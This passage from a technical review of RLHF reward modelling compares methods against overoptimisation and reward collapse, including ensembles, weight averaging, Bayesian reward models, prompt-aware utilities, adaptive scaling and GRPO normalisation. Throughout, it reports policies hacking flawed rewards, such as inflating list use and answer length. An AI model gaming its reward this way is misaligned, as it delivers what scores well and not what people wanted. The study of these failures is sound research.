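Yang and colleagues tested this method against several others by training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons from that dataset and from two other datasets with different kinds of prompts and responses.

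| Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen, new output layers only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Hidden-state regularisation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The first row shows that the hidden states need to change for the model to learn preferences. Label smoothing and margins had inconsistent effects. On the RewardBench benchmark, label smoothing lowered the Gemma model's score from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 72.1. These results all measure accuracy, so they do not test whether label smoothing limits overconfidence, which is its main purpose.

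Yang and colleagues then trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Selecting the best of up to 405 responses with their regularised Mistral reward model raised the gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. Under PPO, gold scores for the baseline methods started to fall early in training, while those for the regularised models kept rising with the learned reward. With 25% of the labels flipped, the regularised models still reached gold scores above 1.0 without a significant decline.

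Hidden-state regularisation thus mainly counters overoptimisation, by making the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar responses. The text loss does not limit the gaps between scores, so the model can still become overconfident, and a sufficiently flexible one can still give every ranking the same scores. The longest policy runs lasted one epoch, so it is unclear whether the gold score would eventually have fallen.

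### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models that train on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If one model overrates a response by accident, the others may not. Suppose five models all score response A at about 2.0 and score response B at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. B has the higher average, 2.2, so a policy trained on averages would still exploit the faulty model. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score instead, which is 1 for B. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance:

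reward = mean − λ × variance

The variance of B's scores is 5.76, so with λ = 0.5 B's reward is −0.68, while A's stays near 2.0. This method is also pessimistic, but it measures uncertainty by the disagreement between models instead of the number of comparisons.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ensembles of five small reward models improved gold scores in best-of-n sampling by about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement between the models, did not. Under PPO, the cautious ensembles still needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's final quality. Every reward model had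 five epochs of training, so these figures do not measure how much an ensemble would help if training stopped after one epoch.

Experiments with human labels were less favourable to ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times. The resulting reward models were then used to pick the best of several summaries. Those picked by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, but separate pretraining is far more expensive.

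Even the more varied ensembles failed to correct some faults. Only about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the members of each ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. If five models all give a bad response a score of 7, the variance is zero and the response keeps its full reward. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it further away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

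Scores from different models are also hard to combine because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. One model might score a pair of responses 1 and 0 and another 101 and 100, so the variance between models is enormous even though they agree completely on the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. This gives all the models a common zero point without limiting the gap between the scores, because 50 and −50 also sum to zero.

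Ensembles of reward models can average out individual errors but not a shared bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors have no shared bias, the gap between the true reward and the best achievable shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Halving the bound on this gap therefore takes four times as many models. If the models do share a bias, the policy converges on the one that the biased reward favours as the ensemble grows. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models together judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still eventually fell while the reward continued to rise.

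Ensembles therefore reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it. They do not protect against complete collapse. If all the models give every ranking the same set of scores, their average does too, and a variance penalty has no effect because the models do not disagree.

Running several large reward models also takes a lot of memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection and argues for ways of estimating uncertainty that need less of both. Ensembles can reduce these demands if their members share most of their parameters. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members differ in small trainable add-ons throughout the network resist reward hacking better than those whose members differ only in the final layer.

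### Averaging the models' weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models to make a single one, which avoids having to run an ensemble. Averaging parameters would normally ruin a neural network, but it works when all the models start from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning then leaves them close enough together that a model midway between two of them is at least as accurate as the two are on average.

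Averaging parameters also treats mislabelled comparisons differently from averaging scores. If all the models in an ensemble memorise the same wrong label, their average score still reflects the mistake. But each model memorises it through different changes to its parameters, and averaging the parameters dilutes those changes while preserving what the models have learned in common. The method should therefore reduce reward overfitting as well as overoptimisation, provided the label errors are random. It would not remove a preference for long answers that all the models learn in a similar way.

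In summarisation experiments, a policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of several models beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, on the paper's oracle preference measure. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak true reward and delayed its decline. The true reward still eventually fell during long policy runs, so policy training still needed a stopping point.

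### Bayesian and adaptive reward models

Some of the newer methods target biases that the whole dataset shares, which ensembles and early stopping leave in place. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from a list of features:

score = θ_1Φ_1 + θ_2Φ_2 + ... + θ_KΦ_K

Here θ_i is how strongly feature i is present in a response, and Φ_i is how much that feature counts across all responses. None of these numbers can be negative, and each has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The training loss penalises distributions that depart from a prior favouring values near zero. A feature must therefore explain enough preferences to justify its weight, and a response gets a large score only with strong support from the data. Duan and colleagues expect this penalty to remove most of the weight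 from misleading features such as length.

On a benchmark whose rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 with the ordinary loss to 0.123. With the same starting model and 40,000 comparisons as in the table above, the Bayesian model scored 74.2, 83.6 and 75.2 on the three datasets, higher than hidden-state regularisation on each. Duan and colleagues report the same figures for the older methods as Yang and colleagues, which suggests that they did not rerun those methods.

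The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 50% of prompts, with 28% ties. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained model's in 51%, with 18% ties. But almost any useful reward model should improve on the starting policy, so these results do not show how much the Bayesian method helped. The paper also reports average gains over the starting policies of 12.15 and 6.57 points for two models on eight standard tests. Averaging the individual scores it lists gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and about two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test.

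A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those people compared in its training data. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore update the reward model throughout policy training. They feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and, after each policy update, retrain its final layers on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed reward model.

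This loop adds no new human judgements. As in iterative data smoothing, the model learns from its own predictions, so an error that determines which response scores highest can reinforce itself. Late in training, the policy's responses become similar and their scores nearly equal, so Huang and colleagues also add a term that makes the scores within each group more distinct. The term first rescales every group to the same spread, then rewards a pattern in which one response scores well above the rest, whatever the prompt. That may give the policy a clearer signal, but it pushes the scores for a bear story and for a factual question towards the same pattern.

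## Changing the utility function by prompt or by pair

Regularisation can keep a reward model's scores finite, but a fully fitted model may still give every ranking of the same length the same set of scores. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues propose changing the objective itself. They replace the single utility function U with one that depends on the prompt x, so that training maximises

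Σ U_x(r_i − r_j), over all pairs with i ranked above j

They recommend U_x(z) = z for closed prompts, which have right and wrong answers, and U_x(z) = −1/z for open-ended ones. For prompts that mix the two, they recommend the log-sigmoid function. Prompts that share a utility function still get the same scores, so the remedy produces three shared lists of scores instead of one.

### Target scores for two prompts

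Two of their examples are "What is the capital city of New Zealand?" and "Write a short story about your best friend". Suppose a labeller ranks six responses to each, and three of the answers about the capital name Wellington while three name Auckland. If scores lie between 0 and 1, full training produces these lists:

| Type of prompt | Utility function | Scores from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
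| Closed | z | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mixed | log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0.85, 0.15, 0, 0 |
| Mixed, with gaps multiplied by 4 | log σ(4z) | 1, 0.91, 0.63, 0.37, 0.09, 0 |
| Open-ended | −1/z | 1, 0.82, 0.61, 0.39, 0.18, 0 |

With a linear utility function, the best response wins five pairs, the second wins four and loses one, and so on, so the six scores enter the sum with weights 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. The sum is largest when the first three scores are 1 and the rest are 0. With −1/z, two nearly equal scores reduce the sum sharply, so maximising it spreads the scores out.

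The two lists lead to different policies. If the KL coefficient is 0.2 and the starting policy gives all six responses in each list the same probability, the exact solution gives each Wellington answer a probability of 33% and the three Auckland answers 0.7% in total. It gives the best story 62%, the second 25% and the third 9%.

Song and colleagues argue that intermediate scores should encourage diverse answers to open-ended prompts. They don't in this example, because the linear utility would have left the top three stories equally likely. But the graded scores preserve the labeller's view that the first story is better than the third. The variety of the policy's stories also depends on the KL coefficient. At 0.5, the best story's probability falls to 36% and the worst still has about 5%.

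The linear utility also has a weakness on closed prompts, because it always scores the top half of the ranking 1 and the bottom half 0. If only one of the six answers names Wellington, two wrong answers still score 1, and if five do, two right answers score 0. Marking equally good answers as ties would put the boundary between the right and wrong answers, but that works with any increasing utility, so closed prompts would no longer need a special one.

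The function −1/z also has to be modified, because early in training the model ranks some pairs wrongly and their gaps are negative. Song and colleagues used −1/(z + 0.1) for positive gaps and z − 10 for the rest. This function has a slope of 100 just above zero and only 1 below it, so a pair that the model barely ranks correctly affects training far more than one it ranks wrongly. At a gap of 0.2 the slope is still about 11, compared with 1 for the linear utility. Open-ended prompts would therefore dominate the updates unless engineers rescaled the functions by constants, which does not change the fully fitted scores.

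### How to label a prompt's type

Song and colleagues suggest three ways to find a prompt's type. Annotators who rank the responses could also rate the prompt from −1 (highly constrained) to 1 (highly open-ended). A language model could make the same judgement at lower cost. Or engineers could sample several responses and label the prompt open-ended if they differ a lot. The utility function is used only in training, so only the training prompts need labels. When scoring responses to a new prompt, the trained network has to recognise the prompt's type from its wording.

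Song and colleagues leave open how to turn a rating into a utility function. One natural rule for a rating s uses the two families they analysed: z^|s| when s is negative, log z when s is zero, and −z^(−s) when s is positive. With many responses, the scores then approach a Beta((1+s)/2, (1+s)/2) distribution. As s rises from −1 to 1, the distribution changes smoothly from two clusters at 0 and 1 to an even spread, so annotators would not have to assign every prompt to one of three types.

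The diversity test can mislabel both closed and open-ended prompts. A model that does not know New Zealand's capital may answer Wellington, Auckland and Christchurch in different samples, which makes a closed question look open-ended. A model that has lost variety through earlier training may write nearly the same story every time, which makes an open-ended prompt look closed. Song and colleagues did not test any of these labelling methods. They assigned the types themselves in their experiment, which used word counts as the true reward.

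The harm from a wrong label depends on which type of question is mislabelled. If the question about the capital gets the open-ended utility, the utility gap between the lowest-ranked Wellington answer and the highest-ranked Auckland answer shrinks from 1 to 0.22. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the odds between those two answers fall from about 148:1 to 3:1, and the wrong answers' total probability rises from 0.7% to 4.4%. The policy also learns to favour some correct answers over others, possibly for trivial reasons.

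Applying the closed utility to the story prompt would put the third and fourth stories a full point apart, though readers might hardly distinguish them. The policy would then nearly stop writing stories like the fourth, and training would not favour the first over the third.

Neither mistake changes the order of the responses, so ranking accuracy on held-out data would not reveal it. Consistent mistakes are the most serious. If a language-model judge treated most medical questions as open-ended, for example, the reward model would learn to give wrong medical answers partial credit.

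### Questions that are partly open

In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong and colleagues object that the scheme needs extra labelling, because someone must know each question's type in advance. They add that it may fail for complex questions with both open and closed parts.

Song and colleagues address both points in the revised version of their paper, although they do not cite Hong and colleagues. They propose the labelling methods above for the first and the log-sigmoid function for the second. Their example of a mixed prompt asks for New Zealand's capital and some interesting stories about it. They reason that log-sigmoid gives some responses a reward of exactly 0 or 1 and spreads out the others, much like a mix of the closed and open-ended patterns.

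Changing the utility function by prompt is only a partial answer. Suppose four of six responses name Wellington and tell stories of varying quality, while the other two name the wrong city. Suitable scores might be 1, 0.85, 0.7, 0.55, 0.05 and 0, with a large gap after the fourth. No single utility function in this framework can produce that list, because Song and colleagues prove that the scores are symmetrical for any strictly concave, increasing utility. The best and worst scores must add up to 1, as must the second best and second worst. Log-sigmoid would give two of the four correct responses the top score, the third 0.85 and the fourth 0.15.

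More recent systems avoid this limit by choosing the reward itself according to the prompt. *OPERA* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, gives mathematics answers a reward of 1 for matching the known solution and 0 otherwise. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it uses a weighted sum of two graded scores. This still requires knowing the type of task in advance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instead writes a separate rubric for each prompt, along with code that checks its strict requirements. A mixed question could then have a strict check for the capital and a graded score for the story. This approach uses no human rankings and no separately trained reward model, so it avoids collapse but doesn't fix it in reward models trained on rankings.

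Some evidence suggests that the distinction between prompts matters in large models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared a rule that checks final answers with a learned reward model. On mathematics prompts, switching between them made little difference. With the reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts. The choice of reward mattered for open-ended quality mainly when prompts allowed answers to differ in more than the final result. If the same holds for the spread of scores, a better spread should help most on open-ended prompts, but this comparison did not vary the reward model's utility function.

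### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong and colleagues' alternative needs no prompt labels. It gives each comparison its own scale, τ, which sets how large a score gap corresponds to a given strength of preference. They derive it from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case within a set of possibilities.

Let d be the preferred response's score minus the other's. The worst case puts a weight q on a loss of −d and the remaining weight, 1 − q, on a loss of zero. It chooses q to maximise

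−qd − τ_0 KL(q, ½), subject to KL(q, ½) ≤ ρ_0

where KL(q, ½) measures how far the two weights are from an even split. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a second penalty, and the two penalties combine into one with the coefficient τ = τ_0 + λ. The worst q is then σ(−d/τ). Substituting it back and dropping a constant gives the loss for one pair:

loss = the minimum over τ of [−τ log σ(d/τ) + ρτ], where ρ = ρ_0 − log 2

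The scale τ must be at least τ_0, and Hong and colleagues cap it at τ_max so that it cannot grow indefinitely. With τ fixed at 1, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. The algorithm starts each pair's scale at 1, adjusts it in three to five quick steps, and then updates the reward model. The policy's training uses only the finished scores.

Proposition 3.1 gives the best scale and gap when a known share p of people prefer one response. For any τ, the best gap is τ log(p/(1−p)). Substituting this into the average loss leaves

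τ × [H(p) + ρ], where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

H(p) is the entropy of people's choices, which is highest when they are evenly split. The expression is linear in τ, so the best scale is at one of its limits. The best scale is τ_0 if H(p) + ρ is positive, which means the preference is ambiguous, and τ_max if it is negative.

If the scale can range from 0.1 to 5 and ρ_0 is 0.1, ρ is about −0.593. When 55% of people prefer a story, H is 0.688 and H + ρ is positive, so the scale is 0.1 and the reward gap is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. When 95% prefer a correct answer, H is 0.199 and H + ρ is negative, so the scale is 5 and the gap is 5 × 2.94 = 14.7. The second gap is about 730 times the first under the adaptive loss, compared with about 15 times under the ordinary loss.

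The switch between limits is abrupt, and with these settings it happens at a share of 72%. Hong and colleagues also describe a variant with a penalty on τ² that removes the upper limit and lets the scale change gradually:

| Share preferring the response | Gap, ordinary loss | Gap, adaptive loss | Gap, variant with τ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 71% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
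| 73% | 0.99 | 4.97 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

In the third column, increasing the share of people by two percentage points makes the gap more than 50 times wider. Surveys of a few labellers cannot measure a share that precisely, so the gradual version seems safer.

### Does the adaptive loss prevent collapse?

In real data, p is unknown and most pairs have one label, so the algorithm sets τ from the model's current gap, d. With the settings above, the best τ is about 1.06 times d whenever that value falls between the limits. Because the minimum over τ depends only on d, the adaptive loss is the same function of the gap for every pair, as the ordinary loss is, so it adds no information about which prompts are open-ended.

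The argument for collapse therefore still applies. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and each prompt has four fully ranked responses, a model fully trained with these settings gives the responses scores of (1, 1, 0, 0) for every prompt. The unscaled Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same scores.

The adaptive loss could also make overfitting worse when scores are unbounded. As a correctly ranked pair's gap grows from 0.09 to 4.7, the slope of the ordinary loss falls from 0.48 to less than 0.01, but that of the adaptive loss stays at 0.28. The adaptive loss therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart at a constant rate even after a network has memorised a stray label.

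The method can help where the network generalises between similar comparisons. If people disagree, labels for similar pairs then conflict, and the adaptive loss exaggerates the resulting difference between clear and ambiguous preferences. Hong and colleagues found that the learned scales followed preference strength. In a dataset of summaries with confidence ratings from 1 to 4, pairs with higher ratings had larger scales on average. But the scales follow the reward gaps, so any reward model whose gaps already followed preference strength would produce this pattern.

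### Results on simulated robots and Llama-2

Hong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots that learn to move. They used the true reward to label pairs of actions, trained a small network on the labels to learn a reward function, and used PPO to train a policy against it. The table gives the policy's best return, a measure of true reward, based on ten random seeds. They chose the settings for the first two columns of results by the policy's true return, and those for the last two by the reward model's accuracy, which is closer to practice because nobody can measure true reward directly.

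| Robot | Ordinary, chosen by return | Adaptive, chosen by return | Ordinary, chosen by accuracy | Adaptive, chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss did better in every comparison, although accuracy hardly changed. For Ant, when the settings were chosen by return, accuracy was 85.6% with the ordinary loss and 85.5% with the adaptive one. This supports the idea that the size of score gaps, as well as their direction, affects a policy.

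Two details weaken the result. The researchers tried six combinations of τ_max and ρ_0 for every setting of the ordinary loss, so the adaptive loss had more chances to produce a good run. They also generated the labels from the true reward without noise, so the experiment does not test disagreement between people. For Ant and Hopper, a τ_max of 1 gave the highest return, so the method only needed to shrink the gaps of ambiguous pairs, not enlarge the others.

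In their language experiments, Hong and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer single questions, with Claude 2 as the judge. The adaptive version had a higher win rate than DPO and two other methods on both tasks, with similar accuracy. In dialogue, the variant with the τ² penalty had a win rate of 56.0% against the starting model, compared with 53.4% for DPO. With 800 test prompts, this 2.6-point difference is about one standard error if the two results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

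*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also uses only preference pairs, but treats the strength of preference as random. Its loss averages the predicted probability over a distribution of possible strengths, which is learned during training. If all preferences are about equally strong, the distribution narrows and the method becomes ordinary DPO. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. All comparisons in the dataset share the same distribution, so this loss does not distinguish closed prompts from open-ended ones either.

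### Using outside evidence of preference strength

A single label does not show whether 55% or 95% of people would agree with it, so some methods collect separate evidence of how strong the preference is. The simplest way to use this evidence is to weight the loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies each pair's loss by a weight based on the square root of the preference's recorded magnitude. It also reduces the loss on pairs that the model already predicts well. Weights change which pairs have the most influence when the network cannot fit them all well. But if a prompt has only one pair, widening the reward gap between its two responses still lowers the loss, whatever the pair's weight.

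*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks the comparisons themselves by evidence of preference strength. A person who chooses quickly may have a stronger preference than one who hesitates, but some people are faster than others. The method therefore groups comparisons in which the signal should mean the same thing, such as those by one annotator. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero at the end. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this order likely.

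Suppose an annotator takes two seconds to prefer Wellington to Auckland and nine seconds to prefer one story to another. Let d_1 and d_2 be the reward model's gaps for these two comparisons. The probability of the observed order is

[e^d_1 / (e^d_1 + e^d_2 + 1)] × [e^d_2 / (e^d_2 + 1)]

The first factor is the probability that the capital comparison ranks first among all three items. The second is the probability that the story comparison ranks above the artificial item, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. If the gaps are 2 for the capital and 0.5 for the story, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.93. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.60 in both cases because it does not depend on which preference is stronger.

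This method changes the fully fitted scores even when each prompt has only two responses. With scores between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry loss gives both prompts a gap of 1, while the ranking loss gives the capital prompt a gap of 1 and the story prompt about 0.66. The collapse argument no longer applies, because the objective compares gaps across prompts and a model can't maximise it one prompt at a time.

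On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched the accuracy and strength estimates of the Bradley-Terry loss with 61% to 83% as much data. It lost this advantage when simulated annotators worked at different speeds and the researchers ranked all their comparisons together instead of in groups. Its accuracy was then 70% to 73%, compared with 76% to 78% for the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper's text describes the ungrouped version as slightly better than the Bradley-Terry loss, but its tables show the reverse.

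Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison. These are the average RewardBench 2 scores over 30 runs of three epochs each:

| Evidence of preference strength | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry loss) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Annotator's own statement (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
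| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Agreement helped, mostly on the safety, mathematics and "Ties" questions. The "Ties" questions have several equally good answers, so this result is relevant to the spread of scores within a prompt. Response times were no better than a random order, possibly because the recorded times also included writing justifications and rating other qualities. At least on this benchmark, using a poor signal is therefore worse than using none.

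The ordinary loss used one person's label for each comparison, so the agreement signal carried extra information. When the researchers used the same agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss, its benchmark score rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The ranking loss therefore seems to make better use of the extra judgements. It matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs, but at four judgements per pair, it needed nearly three times as many judgements.

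On held-out MultiPref comparisons, stated strength reached 73.9% accuracy after three epochs, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary loss. But the ordinary loss had reached 74.2% after two epochs, so stopping it one epoch earlier would remove the apparent advantage of stated strength on this test. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies in four control environments, where the results generally improved but the differences were often within the margin of error. They did not train a language-model policy.

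### Transforming scores after training

It is also possible to leave the reward model alone and change how the policy uses its scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if it would be preferred to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability of this. With the logarithm of that probability as the reward, full training multiplies each response's starting probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient.

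The transformation gives diminishing returns. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, their raw scores differ by 2.3. With a KL coefficient of 1, the policy then raises the likelihood of the second relative to the first tenfold. Most readers would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. The transformed scores differ by only 0.009, which reduces the factor to 1.01. The transformation changes little for poor responses. Improving the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the relative likelihood by a factor of 11 with raw scores and 10 with transformed ones.

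It also limits the damage from an overrated response. The reference has a transformed score of log 0.5, and no response can score above zero. With a KL coefficient of 1, training can therefore favour a response at most twice as strongly as the reference, even if its raw score is infinite.

This formula resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, which applies log σ to the gap between the scores of two ranked responses and determines what scores the reward model learns. Wang and colleagues instead apply log σ to a score the model has already learned, which changes how much the policy gains from raising it. The transformation never changes the order of two responses to a prompt, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. It also cannot undo collapse, because if two prompts have identical scores and engineers choose the reference at the same percentile, the transformed scores are identical too.

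Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and a policy from the PaLM 2 family. For helpfulness, they set the reference near the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. The transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence they compared, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. It also reduced habits that score well without being useful, such as writing lists or telling users to see a professional. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may share some of their biases, but the PaLM 2 judge's results reduce that concern.

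Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, and applying log σ with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. A score of zero has no consistent meaning across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount.

Adding transformed scores also works better when a response has to meet several standards. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the references on helpfulness and the same probability on harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum. The transformed scores favour the first response by a factor of 1.8, because a strong result on one standard can no longer cancel a weak one on the other.

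### Losses with a limited gap

A loss can also stop favouring wider gaps beyond some point. The hinge loss, which Hong and colleagues discuss as an alternative, falls to zero once the preferred response leads by 1, so training doesn't push the pair further apart. IPO, a variant of DPO, penalises the squared distance between each gap and a fixed target m. If a share p of people prefer one response, the best gap under IPO is m(2p − 1), which is 0.1m at 55% and 0.9m at 95%. When everyone agrees, the best gap is m under IPO but infinite under Bradley-Terry.

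These losses address runaway confidence more directly than adaptive scaling does, though Hong and colleagues object that the hinge loss limits how large a difference the model can learn. Neither loss solves collapse. With four fully ranked responses per prompt, the IPO loss gives scores of 0.75m, 0.25m, −0.25m and −0.75m for every prompt. The hinge loss is zero for any scores with neighbours at least 1 apart, so it doesn't force the model to score different prompts alike, but it doesn't train the model to distinguish them either.

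### What each method needs

The methods differ most in the data they require, and only two of them make different fully fitted scores part of the objective:

| Method | Data needed | Can it give prompts different fully fitted scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-aware utility | Rankings of four or more responses, and a type for each training prompt | Yes, between types but not within one |
| Adaptive preference scaling | Pairs alone | No |
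| ResponseRank | Pairs, plus a signal of strength that is comparable within groups | Yes, even with two responses per prompt |
| Log-sigmoid after training | A trained reward model and a reference score for each prompt | No, if the references are at the same percentile |
| IPO | Pairs alone | No |
| Hinge loss | Pairs alone | The loss does not determine them |

Song and colleagues note that most open preference datasets have only a few responses per prompt, usually just one pair. With one pair, every increasing utility function leads to the same two scores, so labelling the prompts in these datasets would have no effect. Engineers would first have to collect longer rankings. If they are paying for more human judgements, they could instead ask several people about each existing pair, which would supply the agreement signal that worked best for ResponseRank.

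## Does changing the objective beat early stopping?

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* presents its prompt-aware utility as a better remedy than stopping the reward model early. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training long enough on rankings makes a reward model collapse.
2. A collapsed reward model produces a worse policy.
3. Early stopping avoids collapse, but only through an arbitrary cut-off that may leave useful features unlearned.
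4. A prompt-aware utility avoids collapse without that cost.

The best-supported claim is that long training causes collapse. It follows from the theorem if every prompt has a complete ranking and the network is flexible enough to fit every ranking. It matters less for the many datasets with only one pair of responses per prompt, where no choice of utility can change the fully fitted scores. The other three claims are harder to establish because they concern trained policies and early-stopped reward models.

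### Does collapse make the policy worse?

Collapse does not change how a reward model ranks the responses to a prompt, and some uses of the model depend only on that ranking. Best-of-n sampling, for example, picks the top-scoring response whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, regardless of the gaps between its scores.

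Ties are the exception. With very long rankings, the unscaled log-sigmoid utility gives about 38% of responses the top score. In best-of-16 sampling, about six responses would then tie for the top score. Choosing among those six at random gives a response that beats 81% of the policy's output on average, compared with 94% for an equally accurate reward model without ties. A real network seldom produces exact ties, but small errors can decide between responses with nearly equal scores. Ties also matter in reinforcement learning, because once nearly all the policy's responses get the top score, their rewards no longer differ and the policy stops improving.

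Some reinforcement learning algorithms discard part of the information in the scores anyway. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several responses to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages. An advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

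| Scores of four responses | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 1.33, 0.48, −0.48, −1.33 |
| 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The scores in the last row span only 0.06, but their advantages are almost the same as those in the row above. GRPO therefore removes the overall spread of the scores for a prompt, whether or not the reward model has collapsed, but it preserves their relative spacing. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the best and second-best bear stories the same advantage, while the graded scores give the best one a larger advantage.

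GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which discards their overall scale and can do harm when they are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has one of 0.03, noise accounts for 90% of the variance, and GRPO magnifies all the differences between scores about 32 times. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference.

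This is indirect evidence that collapse can harm a policy, because a collapsed reward model also magnifies small differences in quality. But the experiment changed the policy's training algorithm, not the reward model, and there are also arguments for keeping the division. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proves that under mild conditions it makes training converge faster, because it adapts the size of each update to the prompt. In Ge's experiments on mathematics problems, different ways of normalising the rewards gave statistically indistinguishable results for 7-billion-parameter models. Mathematics problems have checkable answers, so their rewards probably contain little noise to magnify.

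### Reward variance and the speed of learning

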